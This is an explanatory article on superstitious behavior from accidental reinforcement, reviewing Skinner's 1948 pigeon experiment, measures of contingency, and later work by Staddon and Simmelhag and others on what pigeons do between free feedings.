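# Superstitious behavior from accidental reinforcement in pigeons and humans

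## What accidental reinforcement means

Accidental reinforcement, also called adventitious reinforcement, is the strengthening of an action by a reward that followed it only by chance. Research on it starts by asking whether learners come to act as if an action had produced a reward that happened to arrive just after it. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner concluded that they do, based on hungry pigeons that were fed on a timer regardless of what they did.

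Researchers still disagree about whether accidental reinforcement explains the behavior of Skinner's pigeons. In *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) note that a standard textbook of applied behavior analysis (the use of conditioning in treatment and teaching) cites the pigeons as a powerful demonstration of accidental reinforcement. After reviewing the later experiments, they conclude nearly the opposite, that the consequences of the birds' movements probably had little to do with much of what Skinner saw. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly the result of researchers using the same words for different things.

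### Reinforcement, and behavior that food brings on by itself

A reinforcer is an event, such as getting food when hungry, that makes a behavior more frequent when the event depends on that behavior. If pecking a lit disk on the wall (a "key") opens a food hopper, a hungry pigeon pecks more. If the experimenter then stops the food, pecking gradually declines, which psychologists call extinction.

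Definitions of reinforcement differ on whether the reinforcer must depend on the response. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, trace Skinner's argument to a looser definition, on which a reinforcer strengthens any behavior it follows. Superstition is then almost a logical consequence, because a bird is always doing something, so free food must follow some movement and strengthen it. Staddon and Zhang (1989), in *Response selection in operant learning*, instead define reinforcement so that a response becomes more probable when the reinforcer depends on it, and less probable when the reinforcer stops or comes regardless of responding. If we keep only the first half of their definition, the effect of free food is a question for experiments.

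*Operant conditioning* (Staddon and Cerutti, 2003) defines operant behavior as behavior controlled by its consequences. The usual laboratory example is pecking a key to get food. In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal comes before food whatever the animal does, and the animal starts responding to the signal. Elicited behavior is behavior that an earlier event brings on, whether that event is food or a signal of food.

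Pavlovian conditioning, best known from salivating dogs, can also make pigeons peck. If a key lights up shortly before each feeding, a pigeon will begin to peck the key, even though pecking has no effect on the food. Researchers call this autoshaping. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons kept pecking even when a peck cancelled the food. Since losing the food should have stopped the pecking, this is good evidence that the light was driving it.

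An observer who sees a pigeon peck just before food arrives cannot tell by looking whether the peck is operant or elicited. Staddon and Zhang remark that pecking is both elicited by food and open to operant conditioning. Feeding a bird by the clock does not separate the two processes either. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that psychologists also describe this arrangement as Pavlovian temporal conditioning, in which the time since the last meal serves as a signal. A ritual that develops under such feeding could therefore, in principle, come from either process.

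### Four rules for delivering food

A schedule of reinforcement is a rule for when reinforcers are delivered. Of the four schedules relevant here, two require a response, and the other two are response-independent because they deliver reinforcers based on time alone.

- **Fixed interval (FI):** food comes for the first response after a constant time has passed. On the FI 15-second schedule of Eldridge and colleagues, a pigeon got food the first time it raised its head into an invisible target zone once 15 seconds had gone by.
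- **Variable interval (VI):** the same, except that the wait varies. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, used a VI 30-second schedule in which the first peck at a blue key, after a wait that averaged 30 seconds, brought food.
- **Fixed time (FT):** food comes at constant intervals whatever the animal does. On FT 15 seconds the hopper swings into reach every 15 seconds, whether the pigeon is turning, preening or standing still.
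- **Variable time (VT):** food comes at varying intervals whatever the animal does. On the VT 30-second trials of Gomes-Ng and colleagues the blue key went off and food arrived after an average of 30 seconds, peck or no peck.

A pigeon can have trouble telling a fixed-interval (FI) schedule from a fixed-time (FT) schedule. Once the bird responds steadily, it gets food about every 15 seconds on both FI 15 seconds and FT 15 seconds, and most of its responses on FI earn nothing. The one difference is that food on FI requires a response after the interval ends, while food on FT arrives regardless. A pigeon can't detect this difference unless it pauses long enough to delay the food on FI.

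### Contiguity and contingency

Contiguity is closeness in time between a response and a reinforcer. Contingency is the degree to which the reinforcer is more probable after the response than without it. Skinner deliberately did not separate the two. He began his 1948 paper by writing that to call a reinforcement contingent upon a response "may mean nothing more than that it follows the response", and that conditioning presumably takes place because of "the temporal relation only". Later researchers would call this relation contiguity.

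The usual measure of contingency is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{response}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no response})$$

The contingency between a response and an outcome ranges from +1, where the outcome always follows the response and never occurs without it, to −1, where the response reliably prevents the outcome. At zero, the outcome is equally likely with or without the response. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* likens contingency to a correlation coefficient that runs only from action to outcome.

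Suppose a pigeon often turns in circles, and a device drops food at random moments regardless of what the bird does. An observer divides the session into 100 ten-second windows and records, for each one, whether the bird turned and whether food followed.

| | Food follows | No food |
|---|---|---|
| Bird turns | 40 | 40 |
| Bird does not turn | 10 | 10 |

Of the 50 feedings, 40 came just after a turn, but only because the bird turns so often. Food followed 40 of the 80 windows with a turn and 10 of the 20 without one, so food was equally likely either way (ΔP = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0).

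If only the bottom row changes, so that food follows 2 of the 20 windows without a turn, ΔP rises to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and turning now goes with more food. The 40 pairings of turning with food are unchanged, so a learner that registers only those pairings would treat the two sessions alike.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Rescorla ran a comparison of this kind using signals instead of actions (recounted in Gallistel, 2025, *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*). Two groups of rats received shocks at the same rate while a noise was on. One group also received shocks at that rate between noises, so the noise gave them no information about when shocks would come. The rats' fear of the noise depended on the contingency, meaning whether shocks were more likely with the noise than without it, and not on how often noise and shock were paired. Separate experiments are needed to test whether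 the same is true of actions and food.

An animal can be sensitive to ΔP without calculating it. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a theoretical paper on behavioral teaching for autistic learners, analyzes a common type of model in which the learner also comes to expect food from the situation itself. Free food raises that expectation, so food that follows a response is less surprising and strengthens the response less. Averaged over many responses, the gain in strength is proportional to ΔP, provided that the free food is the same kind as the earned food and no separate cue signals it. But before the bird has learned to expect food in the cage, the first free meal has its full effect in the same equations and strengthens whatever the bird has just done. On this account, accidental reinforcement could be real but temporary.

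Small samples make trouble even for a learner that computes ΔP perfectly. Say that in the first ten windows the pigeon turned eight times, food followed five of the turns, and the two windows without a turn happened to bring nothing. The ΔP that this bird has experienced is 5/8 − 0, or about 0.63, on a schedule whose true value is zero. (People's false judgments of control track coincidental correlations of this sort, according to *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*.)

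Regular feeding can also produce a positive ΔP for a response that has no effect, if the table ignores the time since the last meal. Suppose a bird on FT 15 seconds lingers at the hopper after eating and turns only late in the interval. Food will follow turning more often than it follows lingering, even though turning does nothing to produce it. A fair comparison holds the time since the last meal constant, and at the fifteenth second food comes whether or not the bird turns. Skinner conceded something close to this when he wrote that a 15-second clock in effect bases reinforcement on whatever responses frequently occur 15 seconds after the last reinforcement.

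Gallistel makes a more basic objection, that probabilities are the wrong quantity when events can happen at any moment. The ten-second windows in the example are arbitrary. With one-second windows there are still 50 feedings, but the number of windows without food rises from 50 to 950, and both probabilities approach zero as the windows shrink. Gallistel would instead divide the rate of reinforcement looking forward from a response by the overall rate in that situation. When food comes at random moments, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm, which measures the information the response carries about food, is zero, so the two measures agree in that case.

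The ratio of rates and ΔP treat single events differently. In Gallistel's example, an animal has spent six hours in a chamber when a noise comes on, and a shock follows one second later. The ratio of rates is 21,600 to 1, which makes one pairing strong evidence. Probabilities don't capture this, because at that point the noise and the chamber have each occurred once, and each time with a shock. By the same calculation, if meals come every 15 seconds and a pigeon turns one second before a meal, the ratio is only about 15 to 1. ΔP is still commonly used in the field, and it works well enough in experiments with distinct trials.

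Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions or events were responsible for an outcome. Staddon and Zhang describe the problem for animals as how reinforcement selects one activity over the others, and they observe that most learning theorists have answered it by appealing to closeness in time. Reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are programs that learn from numerical rewards, face the same problem. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action affects an outcome. The most common algorithms also rely on time, giving an action less credit the longer ago it happened. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, calls time an imperfect proxy for relevance.

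### Three things that go by the name of superstition

Superstitious behavior is behavior that develops or persists as if it produced an outcome, even though the outcome does not depend on it. This definition describes what the learner does without specifying the cause, and accidental reinforcement is one proposed cause. Researchers have applied the word "superstition" to at least three findings, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

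In Skinner's procedure, the experimenter takes an animal with no relevant training, delivers food by the clock from the start, regardless of what the animal does, and watches what develops. Accidental reinforcement might explain any ritual that appears, but the food or the approach of mealtime might also have elicited it. If the movement depends on chance, different animals should develop different rituals. Eldridge and colleagues note that in two later studies, different birds made much the same movements just before food, which is some evidence for elicitation.

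**Persistence of a trained response.** In these experiments, the animal first learns a response that produces food, for example on a fixed-interval (FI) schedule. The experimenter then switches to a fixed-time (FT) schedule, which delivers food whether or not the animal responds. Reviewers disagree on how much responding survives. Eldridge and colleagues gave the typical finding as continued responding at a reduced level, while Ingvarsson and Fernandez, covering several of the same experiments, stress that key pecking often fell to near zero. Even strong persistence would not show that chance can *create* a ritual, because genuine reinforcement created the response. Persistence also might not show much of an error, because a bird that keeps pecking after the switch still finds food soon after its pecks, and until it pauses, it cannot observe that food comes without them.

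A person may hold a false belief about cause, such as that pressing a button turns on a light that in fact comes on by itself. Such beliefs don't always match behavior. Someone may touch wood without really believing it helps, or be sure of a lucky number and never bet on it. Something similar may be true of pigeons. Gomes-Ng and colleagues had pigeons report, by choosing between two keys, whether an event had depended on their pecking. They concluded that an animal may be able to detect the real contingency and still act against it because of a bias. With people, researchers may wrongly infer behavior from belief. Ingvarsson and Fernandez criticize some experiments for treating participants' statements about their own control as proof of superstitious behavior without looking at what the participants did.

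The three still get mixed up. Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, say that superstitions are primarily beliefs, but they base their account of how such beliefs form largely on Skinner's pigeons, whose beliefs nobody measured. They also describe a hopper that delivered food five seconds after the pigeon pecked it, and then the case in which a clock controls the hopper. Skinner's paper describes no pecking arrangement, and its five seconds was how long the food stayed within reach. This error matters because a bird that had earned food by pecking before the clock took over would be a test of whether learned behavior persists, and would provide little evidence about whether free food can create a new ritual.

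## Skinner's 1948 observation of eight hungry pigeons

Skinner cut each pigeon's food until the bird weighed 75 percent of its well-fed weight, then put it in an experimental cage for a few minutes a day. Whatever the bird was doing, a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals. The interval was typically 15 seconds, though he also tried one and two minutes.

Six of the eight birds developed a response so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when they counted it:

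- One bird turned counterclockwise about the cage, making two or three turns between feedings.
- One repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner.
- One tossed its head, as if lifting an invisible bar.
- Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, with a sharp movement from right to left and a slower return, sometimes taking a few steps.
- One made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it.

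The other two birds developed no clear response. Skinner had not seen any of these movements in noticeable strength while the birds were getting used to the cage, before the hopper started operating. Every bird except the turning one nearly always performed in the same part of the cage, usually facing some feature of it. The birds typically repeated their movements five or six times in 15 seconds.

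### A loop of chance pairings

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas call Skinner's explanation a positive feedback loop. If the hopper appears while a bird happens to be lifting its head, the bird then lifts its head more often, so it is more likely to be lifting it when the hopper next appears. That second coincidence strengthens the movement further. Extinction weakens the movement, because the bird also lifts its head many times without getting food. A ritual develops if reinforcement strengthens the movement faster than extinction weakens it.

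Skinner wrote no equations, but a small model makes the balance explicit. Let $p$ be the probability that the bird is making a given movement at any moment, and $T$ the number of seconds between feedings. Food catches the bird in the act with probability $p$, and each time it does, $p$ closes a fraction $a$ of its distance to 1. Unrewarded repetitions lower $p$ by $cTp$ per interval, since a longer wait leaves room for more of them. On average, then:

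$$\text{change in } p \text{ per feeding} = a\,p(1-p) - cTp$$

A rare movement becomes more common only if $a$ is greater than $cT$, and it levels off at $p = 1 - cT/a$. With the invented values $a = 0.3$ and $c = 0.005$, it levels off at 0.75 when food comes every 15 seconds and at 0.5 when food comes every 30 seconds, and it dies out when food comes every 60 seconds.

Short intervals should therefore work better, and Skinner reported that 15 seconds was very effective for birds this hungry, while one minute was much less so. His second reason was that a bird is more likely to be doing what it was doing at the last meal if the next one comes soon. A hundred photographs of a pigeon taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew would look much alike, he wrote, with the bird near the hopper and probably facing its wall. A hundred taken at ten seconds would show the bird all over the cage.

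For this second reason, different birds should develop different rituals only when the interval is long enough for behavior to vary and short enough that extinction does not outweigh reinforcement. At very short intervals, Skinner expected birds to hold their heads toward the opening where the hopper had disappeared. By his description of the photographs, 15 seconds is long enough for behavior to vary, so his birds should have differed.

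The form of a ritual should also drift. When a pigeon has to peck a key for food, a peck that misses the key produces none, which limits how far the movement can change. Free food arrives whatever the pigeon does, so any variant of the ritual that happens to come before food can replace the earlier form. If a ritual dies out completely and free feeding then resumes, the pigeon may by chance develop a different one.

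The small model does not reproduce one of Skinner's observations. Once a bird had an established response, he could lengthen the interval between feedings, and one bird kept responding at a high rate at two minutes with no sign of weakening. In the model, a movement that cannot become established at two-minute intervals cannot persist at them either. To account for the observation, extinction in the model would have to slow down once a bird was used to occasional food. This is plausible, since responses that are only occasionally followed by food usually take longer to extinguish.

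Other researchers also started with short intervals. Cuellar (1972), in *Some Discriminative Functions of an Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*, describes an experiment in which Ferster delayed food after a response and gradually lengthened the delay to 60 seconds, with no observable change in the rate of responding. Ferster proposed that during a delay of a few seconds the animal tends to repeat some particular behavior, which the food then strengthens by accident, and that this behavior persists as the delay grows.

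### The bird that hopped

Skinner made a mechanical record of only one bird, which he fed once a minute. Its ritual began as a sharp movement of the head to the left. The movement became more energetic, until the whole body turned and the bird took a step or two. After many hours, the bird was hopping distinctly from its right foot to its left. Skinner then stood it on a tambour, a drum-like device connected to an electrical contact that registered each hop.

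After eating, one bird waited 10 to 20 seconds, then hopped rapidly until the next meal. Skinner stressed that this pattern matched the usual record of a pigeon that earns its food at regular intervals. The match is weak evidence that the hopping was operant, because a movement elicited by the approach of mealtime could also start late in the interval and continue until food came.

When Skinner turned the clock off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it was making few or no hops in 10 or 15 minutes. When he restarted the clock, the hopping came back. The first meal had a slight effect and the second a greater one, and the rate then climbed smoothly to its old level. Skinner extinguished the hopping and restarted the clock once more, but this time the bird began walking around the cage and never went back to hopping.

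Both outcomes are compatible with the loop, so they test it only weakly. The return of the hopping is also hard to explain on Skinner's account. The bird had hardly hopped for 20 minutes, so it was probably not hopping when the first free food arrived, yet hopping increased. The food may have reminded the bird of earlier sessions, in which it had learned to hop while food kept coming, or it may have elicited the hopping directly.

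The switch to walking is better evidence for chance, because the same food in the same cage was now followed by a different movement in the same bird. But it is a single switch in a single bird, and Skinner gave no count of the walking. (Timberlake and Lucas later ran an extinction test of their own.)

### Card players, bowlers and the clock

Skinner wrote that the experiment "might be said to demonstrate a sort of superstition" and compared the pigeons to people. A card player who wins a few times after performing a ritual may keep performing it through many losses. A bowler who has released the ball keeps twisting an arm and shoulder as if to steer it.

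Skinner thought the bowler's twist and the card player's ritual differed in where the movement comes from. The twist resembles movements that steer the ball while it is still in the hand, whereas a ritual for changing one's luck at cards generally has no such source. He compared the pigeons to the card players because different birds did different things, so the analogy depends on variety among a handful of birds. If their movements came from the ordinary ways pigeons look for food, the bowler would be the closer match. Skinner left some room for this possibility, writing that he was still investigating whether pigeons have unlearned behavior suited to producing particular effects.

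Skinner also conceded that the 15-second clock, which already favors the limited set of things pigeons tend to do at the fifteenth second, favors an even narrower set once a meal has strengthened one of them. The bowler's case is similar, because the ball's path affects how the bowler twists, and the two stay related even though the twisting has no effect on the ball.

The concession means that the pairings are not entirely accidental, since the length of the interval helps determine which movements food will follow. If so, changing the interval before any ritual has formed should change which rituals develop, in line with what untrained pigeons usually do that long after a meal. Skinner did not report testing this.

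### What eight birds can show

Agreement between two observers is decent evidence that six birds made distinct, repeated movements. It is not evidence about how the movements arose. Skinner published no counts for any bird except the hopping one, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe nearly all the rest of his evidence as anecdotal. Steele adds that Skinner did not report how many sessions the birds had or how he identified the responses. (Steele also lists the number of birds as missing, but Skinner did describe eight cases.)

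In comparing the original method with later ones, Timberlake and Lucas put question marks beside the size of the chamber and the birds' previous experience, and guessed that each bird had only one or two sessions. Previous experience matters because an old habit can look like a new ritual. Cuellar cites Ferster and Skinner's warning that a pigeon being trained to peck a key often develops a long-lasting, pendulum-like swing if the experimenter gives food as its head moves past the key. Two of the birds in the 1948 experiment swung like pendulums. Skinner didn't see the swing before the food began, but the food could have revived an old habit.

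The most damaging omission is timing. Skinner argued that food strengthens whatever the bird is doing when the hopper appears. Checking this would require a record of what each bird was doing at the first few feedings and whether that movement became its ritual. Skinner wrote that the conditioning process is "usually obvious", but he published no such record. He also didn't report whether the head tosses, for example, came just before food or earlier in the interval. If a bird regularly stopped tossing its head several seconds before the hopper appeared, accidental reinforcement would be a poor explanation.

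The only comparison condition was the period before the hopper began to operate. Comparing the birds before and after suggests that the feeding changed their behavior, but we would expect this whether the food reinforced the movements or elicited them. To separate these two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the feeding schedule the same and vary only which movement the food followed.

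According to Cuellar, Herrnstein suggested an explanation between these two, in which chance pairings only exaggerated movements that were already dominant in pigeons. Pigeons typically bob their heads and peck. Skinner's remark that the rituals were absent at first doesn't rule this out, since a hungry pigeon may favor different movements once food starts arriving.

Skinner stood by his original observation in *Upon Further Reflection*, writing that he was "quite sure" of it and had often repeated it in lectures. By then, however, researchers who coded pigeons' behavior throughout the interval had found much more similarity between birds than he had.

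### A light that makes no difference

At the end of the 1948 paper, Skinner suggested that a signal for food could have the same effect as food itself. If a light signals that a pigeon's responses will now produce food, the light coming on is rewarding and may strengthen whatever the bird was doing at that moment. He had often seen pigeons turn, twist or flap their wings in such experiments, though many of these habits were short-lived when the signals came a minute apart.

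In 1957, Morse and Skinner described what they called a second type of superstition, also known as sensory superstition, in which an irrelevant light changes how fast a bird makes a response that does produce food. According to Cuellar, they trained a pigeon to peck an orange disk on a variable-interval (VI) 30-minute schedule. Once an hour, the disk turned blue for four minutes, at times unrelated to the food. While the disk was blue, the pecking slowed down in some cases, which they called a negative superstition, and sped up in others, which they called a positive one.

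The schedule provides about two meals an hour, and the disk is blue for 4 minutes out of 60, so a meal falls due while it is blue only about once every seven and a half hours. By chance, a bird could easily go a whole day's session without a meal in blue, or get two close together.

Once the pecking rate has changed, the schedule tends to keep it that way. If the bird has stopped pecking when the disk is blue, a meal that falls due during blue is held until the disk turns orange, and the first peck at orange collects it. The bird then gets no food in blue, but only because it doesn't peck then. A bird that pecks quickly in blue collects every meal that falls due during blue.

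Sensory superstition differs from the rituals Skinner saw in 1948 because the response earns food and only the light is irrelevant. It concerns when an animal makes a response that works, so it isn't evidence about whether free food creates new movements. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also suggest that autoshaping may cause the pecking. That could explain why a bird pecks faster during the light, but it doesn't obviously explain why one would slow down.

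Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons and a red light that came on four times a session, for 30 seconds or a minute. Food was much more frequent, on a VI 1-minute schedule. Cuellar divided the number of pecks during the light by the total number during the light and an equal period just before it, so 0.5 meant no change and 0 meant that the bird had stopped pecking. Over 45 sessions, both birds sometimes pecked more slowly during the light and sometimes faster. One tended to change in the same direction for several sessions, while the other often switched direction from one presentation to the next.

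Both birds' pecking slowed most when the light was first introduced, before chance pairings could have had much influence. Cuellar concluded that the birds first responded to the light by pecking less, and that accidental reinforcement then maintained the lower rate.

Starr and Staddon reached a view similar to Cuellar's in *Sensory superstition on multiple interval schedules* (1982). They showed pigeons five stimuli in an irregular order, with the same food schedule during each. Each bird developed its own stable pattern of responding faster to some stimuli than to others. Ranking five rates from highest to lowest will always show some differences, so Starr and Staddon also tested a single stimulus throughout, and the differences nearly disappeared. The differences were largest on variable schedules with long waits for food and short presentations, when a bird would get few meals per presentation.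 Starr and Staddon suggested that the birds initially reacted differently to the stimuli, and that food then maintained the differences, possibly through chance pairings.

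## What pigeons do second by second between feedings

Skinner had not reported when pigeons perform their rituals. To find out, Staddon and Simmelhag recorded what the birds did in every second between feedings (*The "Superstition" Experiment*, 1971). The birds differed in what they did early in the interval, but nearly all of them came to do the same thing just before food. For most of them, this was not the behavior that food had usually followed at the start of training.

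### The experiment

Staddon and Simmelhag kept six pigeons at 80 percent of their free-feeding weight. Four of the birds got free food on a fixed-time (FT) 12-second schedule and a variable-time (VT) schedule averaging about 8 seconds, one after the other. Each meal lasted two seconds, and a daily session ended after 64 meals. The birds spent 26 to 111 sessions on each schedule.

Two of these four birds then moved to a fixed-interval (FI) 12-second schedule, on which the first peck at a lit key after 12 seconds produced food. The other two pigeons in the study had only the FI schedule. Comparing FT with FI shows how much difference it makes when food depends on pecking.

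Before introducing food, the experimenters watched each bird in the chamber for 3 to 15 sessions and began a list of activities, which eventually had 16 entries. Simmelhag recorded these with buttons, pressing once for every peck or quarter turn and holding the button down for activities that lasted, such as preening or keeping the head in the magazine (the opening where the food appears). She did all the coding, and the paper reports no check against a second observer, so the results depend on her judgment of what counted as a peck.

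### Interim and terminal behavior

After weeks of training, each bird's behavior between feedings had two parts. Interim behavior filled the early and middle seconds, when food was unlikely. Terminal behavior began later and usually continued until food arrived.

On the FT schedule, terminal behavior began 6 to 8 seconds after food. Four birds were each observed on two schedules of free food, and in seven of the eight cases the terminal behavior was pecking toward the wall that held the magazine. The exception was Bird 29, which kept its head in the magazine on the VT schedule and started pecking only after moving to FT. The birds pecked at different spots on the wall, and on the FT schedule Bird 49 alternated pecking with rapidly shaking its head from side to side.

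Interim behavior varied more from bird to bird. The most frequent were pecking at the floor, turning in quarter circles, flapping the wings, sidestepping along the magazine wall, and wandering with the beak touching the ceiling. Some of these look a lot like the rituals Skinner listed. But interim behavior rarely came right before food, so if Skinner's turning bird turned early in the interval, food did not arrive just after the turns.

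The birds also performed their activities in a consistent order. In the last three sessions on each schedule, two to five sequences covered most of a bird's 192 intervals. A bird might skip an activity, but it never performed one out of order. For some birds, the order was less consistent early in training. In the first three sessions, it took 19 different sequences to cover 160 of Bird 31's intervals.

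An activity that started later in the interval also ended sooner, which suggests that what a bird did depended more on the time since its last meal than on what it had just been doing. This was one reason Staddon and Simmelhag rejected the idea that each activity triggered the next.

Making food depend on a key peck changed the birds' behavior little. Bird 47 went straight from free food to the fixed-interval schedule and kept nearly the same pattern, and many of its key pecks were too weak to operate the switch. By Simmelhag's count, the birds pecked no faster when pecking produced food. The main difference was that free-fed birds spread their pecks over the magazine wall.

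This matters for experiments that count only key pecks. Richard Herrnstein had found that pigeons pecked a key more slowly when food was free than when they had to earn it. Some of the missing pecks may have landed on the wall, where no switch would register them.

### Pecking follows the odds of food

Terminal behavior appeared when food was likely. On the FT schedule, food never came before the twelfth second, and the birds spent the first half of the interval on other behavior. On the VT schedule, food could come as early as three seconds after the last meal, and the birds began their terminal behavior after about two seconds.

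The VT schedule allowed a finer test. The experimenters programmed it with a loop of film containing 31 intervals. Thirty lasted between 3 and 13 seconds, and one lasted 21. Once 13 seconds had passed without food, the bird had to be in the long interval, with eight seconds left to wait.

Bird 47 behaved as if it had learned this. Its pecking dropped about 14 seconds after food, and it briefly went back to turning in quarter circles, as it did just after a meal. Then it resumed pecking. A second bird, identified in the paper as 31 in one place and 29 in another, showed a smaller drop in pecking without the turning.

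The dip is suggestive, but it is based on only about six long intervals per bird. The long interval occurred once in 31 meals, or about twice a session, and the analysis covered three sessions.

Even from a reliable dip in pecking at the fifteenth second, we could not tell whether the pecking was operant or elicited. A bird might peck less then because food had never followed pecks made at that moment, or because the moment had come to signal no food. Staddon and Simmelhag classed terminal behavior as operant, since pecking that earns food varies with the probability of food in much the same way. They based their case against Skinner on how the pecking began.

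### How pecking took over

For the first few sessions of free food, three of the four birds kept their heads in the magazine more than they did anything else. All three then switched to pecking at the wall. On Skinner's account, keeping their heads in the magazine should have become stronger instead, because food followed it more often than any other act.

The table shows when each bird first pecked the magazine wall. The last column multiplies the number of earlier sessions by 64 meals.

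| Bird | Earlier experiments? | First pecked the magazine wall | Free meals before that session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Yes | Session 1, on FT | 0 |
| 49 | No | Session 8, on FT | 448 |
| 47 | No | Session 28, on VT | 1,728 |
| 29 | Yes | Session 38 (the 12th on FT, after 26 on VT) | 2,368 |

Bird 49 is the clearest case, because it had no experimental history and had not pecked the wall in any earlier session. According to Steele, it spent more than 90 percent of the last two seconds before food with its head in the magazine, which works out to roughly 400 of its first 448 meals. In the eighth session it abruptly switched to pecking. (Steele adds that the other five pigeons made a similar switch, but only four birds had free food, and one of those pecked from the first session.)

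In the previous section's small model of Skinner's loop, wall pecking started at $p = 0$, where the expected change is zero, and keeping the head in the magazine started close to the model's maximum. A bird that followed the model would have kept its head in the magazine permanently.

Staddon (2020) reprints Bird 49's graph in *The Role of Theory in Behavior Analysis* and argues that accidental reinforcement was not the source of the pecking. A defender of Skinner could reply that the bird first pecked the wall for some other reason, food happened to follow, and this reinforcement led to more pecking. That could explain why the pecking lasted, since food followed it regularly from then on, but not why a few chance pairings of food with pecking outweighed hundreds with the head in the magazine. Pecking also reached full strength almost immediately, whereas a behavior reinforced by chance should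 usually take a while to build up.

Some researchers still give closeness in time the main role. López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025), in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, hold that a response can come under a reinforcer's control just by occurring near it in time, and that the effect shrinks exponentially as the delay grows. But they add that the reinforcer has to be relevant to the response. Each meal might then strengthen pecking much more than it strengthens keeping the head in the magazine, which would make pecking's takeover less puzzling. The outcome would depend heavily on what kind of act pecking is for a pigeon, as well as on closeness in time.

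### Variation and elimination

Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that learning, like evolution, combines variation and selection. Variation supplies behavior suited to the situation before reinforcement has had any effect. Its sources include habits from similar situations, exploration, and responses typical of the species. Reinforcement then selects only by eliminating behavior that is less closely tied to food, and whatever remains comes to predominate.

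If reinforcement can only eliminate responses, rather than "stamp in" the one before it as is usually thought, it should eliminate little when food comes regardless of behavior. Staddon and Simmelhag compared this to breeding white mice for 20 generations without selecting for color. The last generation is white because the first one was, not because of "accidental selection". Likewise, a pigeon's eventual behavior on free food should mostly reflect the tendencies pigeons bring to the situation.

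They also doubted that an animal would keep confusing real and accidental effects of its behavior. When we turn our heads, the image on the eye moves, but we don't see the room spin, because the brain separates the changes we cause from other changes. It would be odd if learning had no comparable safeguard. They conceded that after only one or a few meals an animal can't yet tell whether its behavior mattered, so a brief superstition is possible, but they objected to using the same explanation for behavior that lasts for months.

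Skinner had argued elsewhere that animals are prone to superstition because they learn quickly. If an animal always needed three reinforcements before its behavior changed, he wrote, superstitious behavior would be unlikely. Staddon and Simmelhag replied that this assumes a pigeon rarely repeats a movement unless food follows it. If a pigeon will make the same movement 20 times in a row anyway, food can follow it several times by chance, and even a slow learner could acquire the habit. We can therefore infer little about how fast a bird learns from how quickly a ritual appears.

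Staddon and Simmelhag's theory does not easily explain their own main result. If reinforcement eliminates behavior that is less closely tied to food, it is unclear why the pigeons stopped keeping their heads in the magazine, since food followed that behavior at least as reliably as it later followed pecking. The change has to come from variation, and Staddon and Simmelhag admitted that they did not know which source of variation eventually favored pecking. They also acknowledged that a theory that can add principles of variation at will risks explaining "everything—and nothing". Their experiment is stronger evidence against Skinner's explanation than for their own.

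Their account of interim behavior was also tentative. They suggested that when food is improbable, the motive to seek food is suppressed and other motives grow stronger. In the wild, this would lead an animal to stop waiting at an empty feeding place and attend to its other needs. They thought the excessive drinking of rats fed intermittently had the same cause.

Timberlake and Lucas objected that interim behavior may be related to food. Pigeons feeding on the ground often eat at one spot and then move away while still searching, much as a caged pigeon circles away from the hopper. They also found the division into interim and terminal behavior too neat, because circling sometimes filled the whole interval and sometimes did not occur at all. Staddon later added a middle category, facultative behavior, for activities, such as wheel running, that can occur between the other two when the interval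 is long enough.

### Stimulus substitution

Pigeons eat by pecking, which suggests a simple explanation for why pecking became the dominant behavior. In stimulus substitution, a signal for food comes to produce the same response as food, as with Pavlov's salivating dogs. For a pigeon on an FT 12-second schedule, the signal would be the time since the last meal, and the response would be pecking. This explanation doesn't require pecking to have been paired with food by chance.

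Staddon and Simmelhag thought this principle described most of their results, but they gave several reasons not to rely on it entirely. Bird 29 kept its head in the magazine for 37 sessions before it switched to pecking, and other laboratories had informally seen behavior other than pecking last for long periods. The principle also does not explain why the birds pecked the wall, where there was no grain. And Howard Rachlin had obtained spontaneous key pecking from pigeons by reducing electric shock instead of giving food, although shock does not obviously make a pigeon peck.

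In another case, the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland fed a chicken for a series of actions that ended with standing on a platform for 15 seconds. The chicken began to scratch vigorously at the floor while it waited. Chickens scratch to look for food, but scratching does not resemble eating, so it is not a copy of their response to food.

Staddon and Simmelhag therefore suggested a looser account, in which a reliable signal puts the animal into a state, or "mood", that makes many kinds of food-related behavior likely, and the surroundings help determine which kind appears. A lit key gives pigeons something to peck at, which might explain why they usually peck it after fewer than a hundred pairings of the light with food, yet take much longer to peck a blank wall.

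Timberlake and Lucas doubted that the wall pecking was a form of eating. The pecks they saw in their own birds were mostly glancing contacts low on the wall and sideways sweeps of the beak across the floor, which looked more like searching. They also warned that some researchers had counted head bobs as pecks. Simmelhag's category, "pecking movements" directed at the wall, does not clearly require the beak to touch it. Timberlake and Lucas did not think miscounting could explain all the reported pecking, because other experiments had clearly produced real pecks.

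### Whether Skinner saw an earlier phase

In *Upon Further Reflection*, excerpted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's site, Skinner calls the effect of accidental reinforcers "some of the best evidence of the power of operant conditioning". He suggests that this may be why people such as Staddon and Simmelhag had challenged it. He cites his lecture demonstrations and adds that a hungry pigeon fed every 20 seconds will soon show "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography", meaning that no one can predict what form the movement will take.

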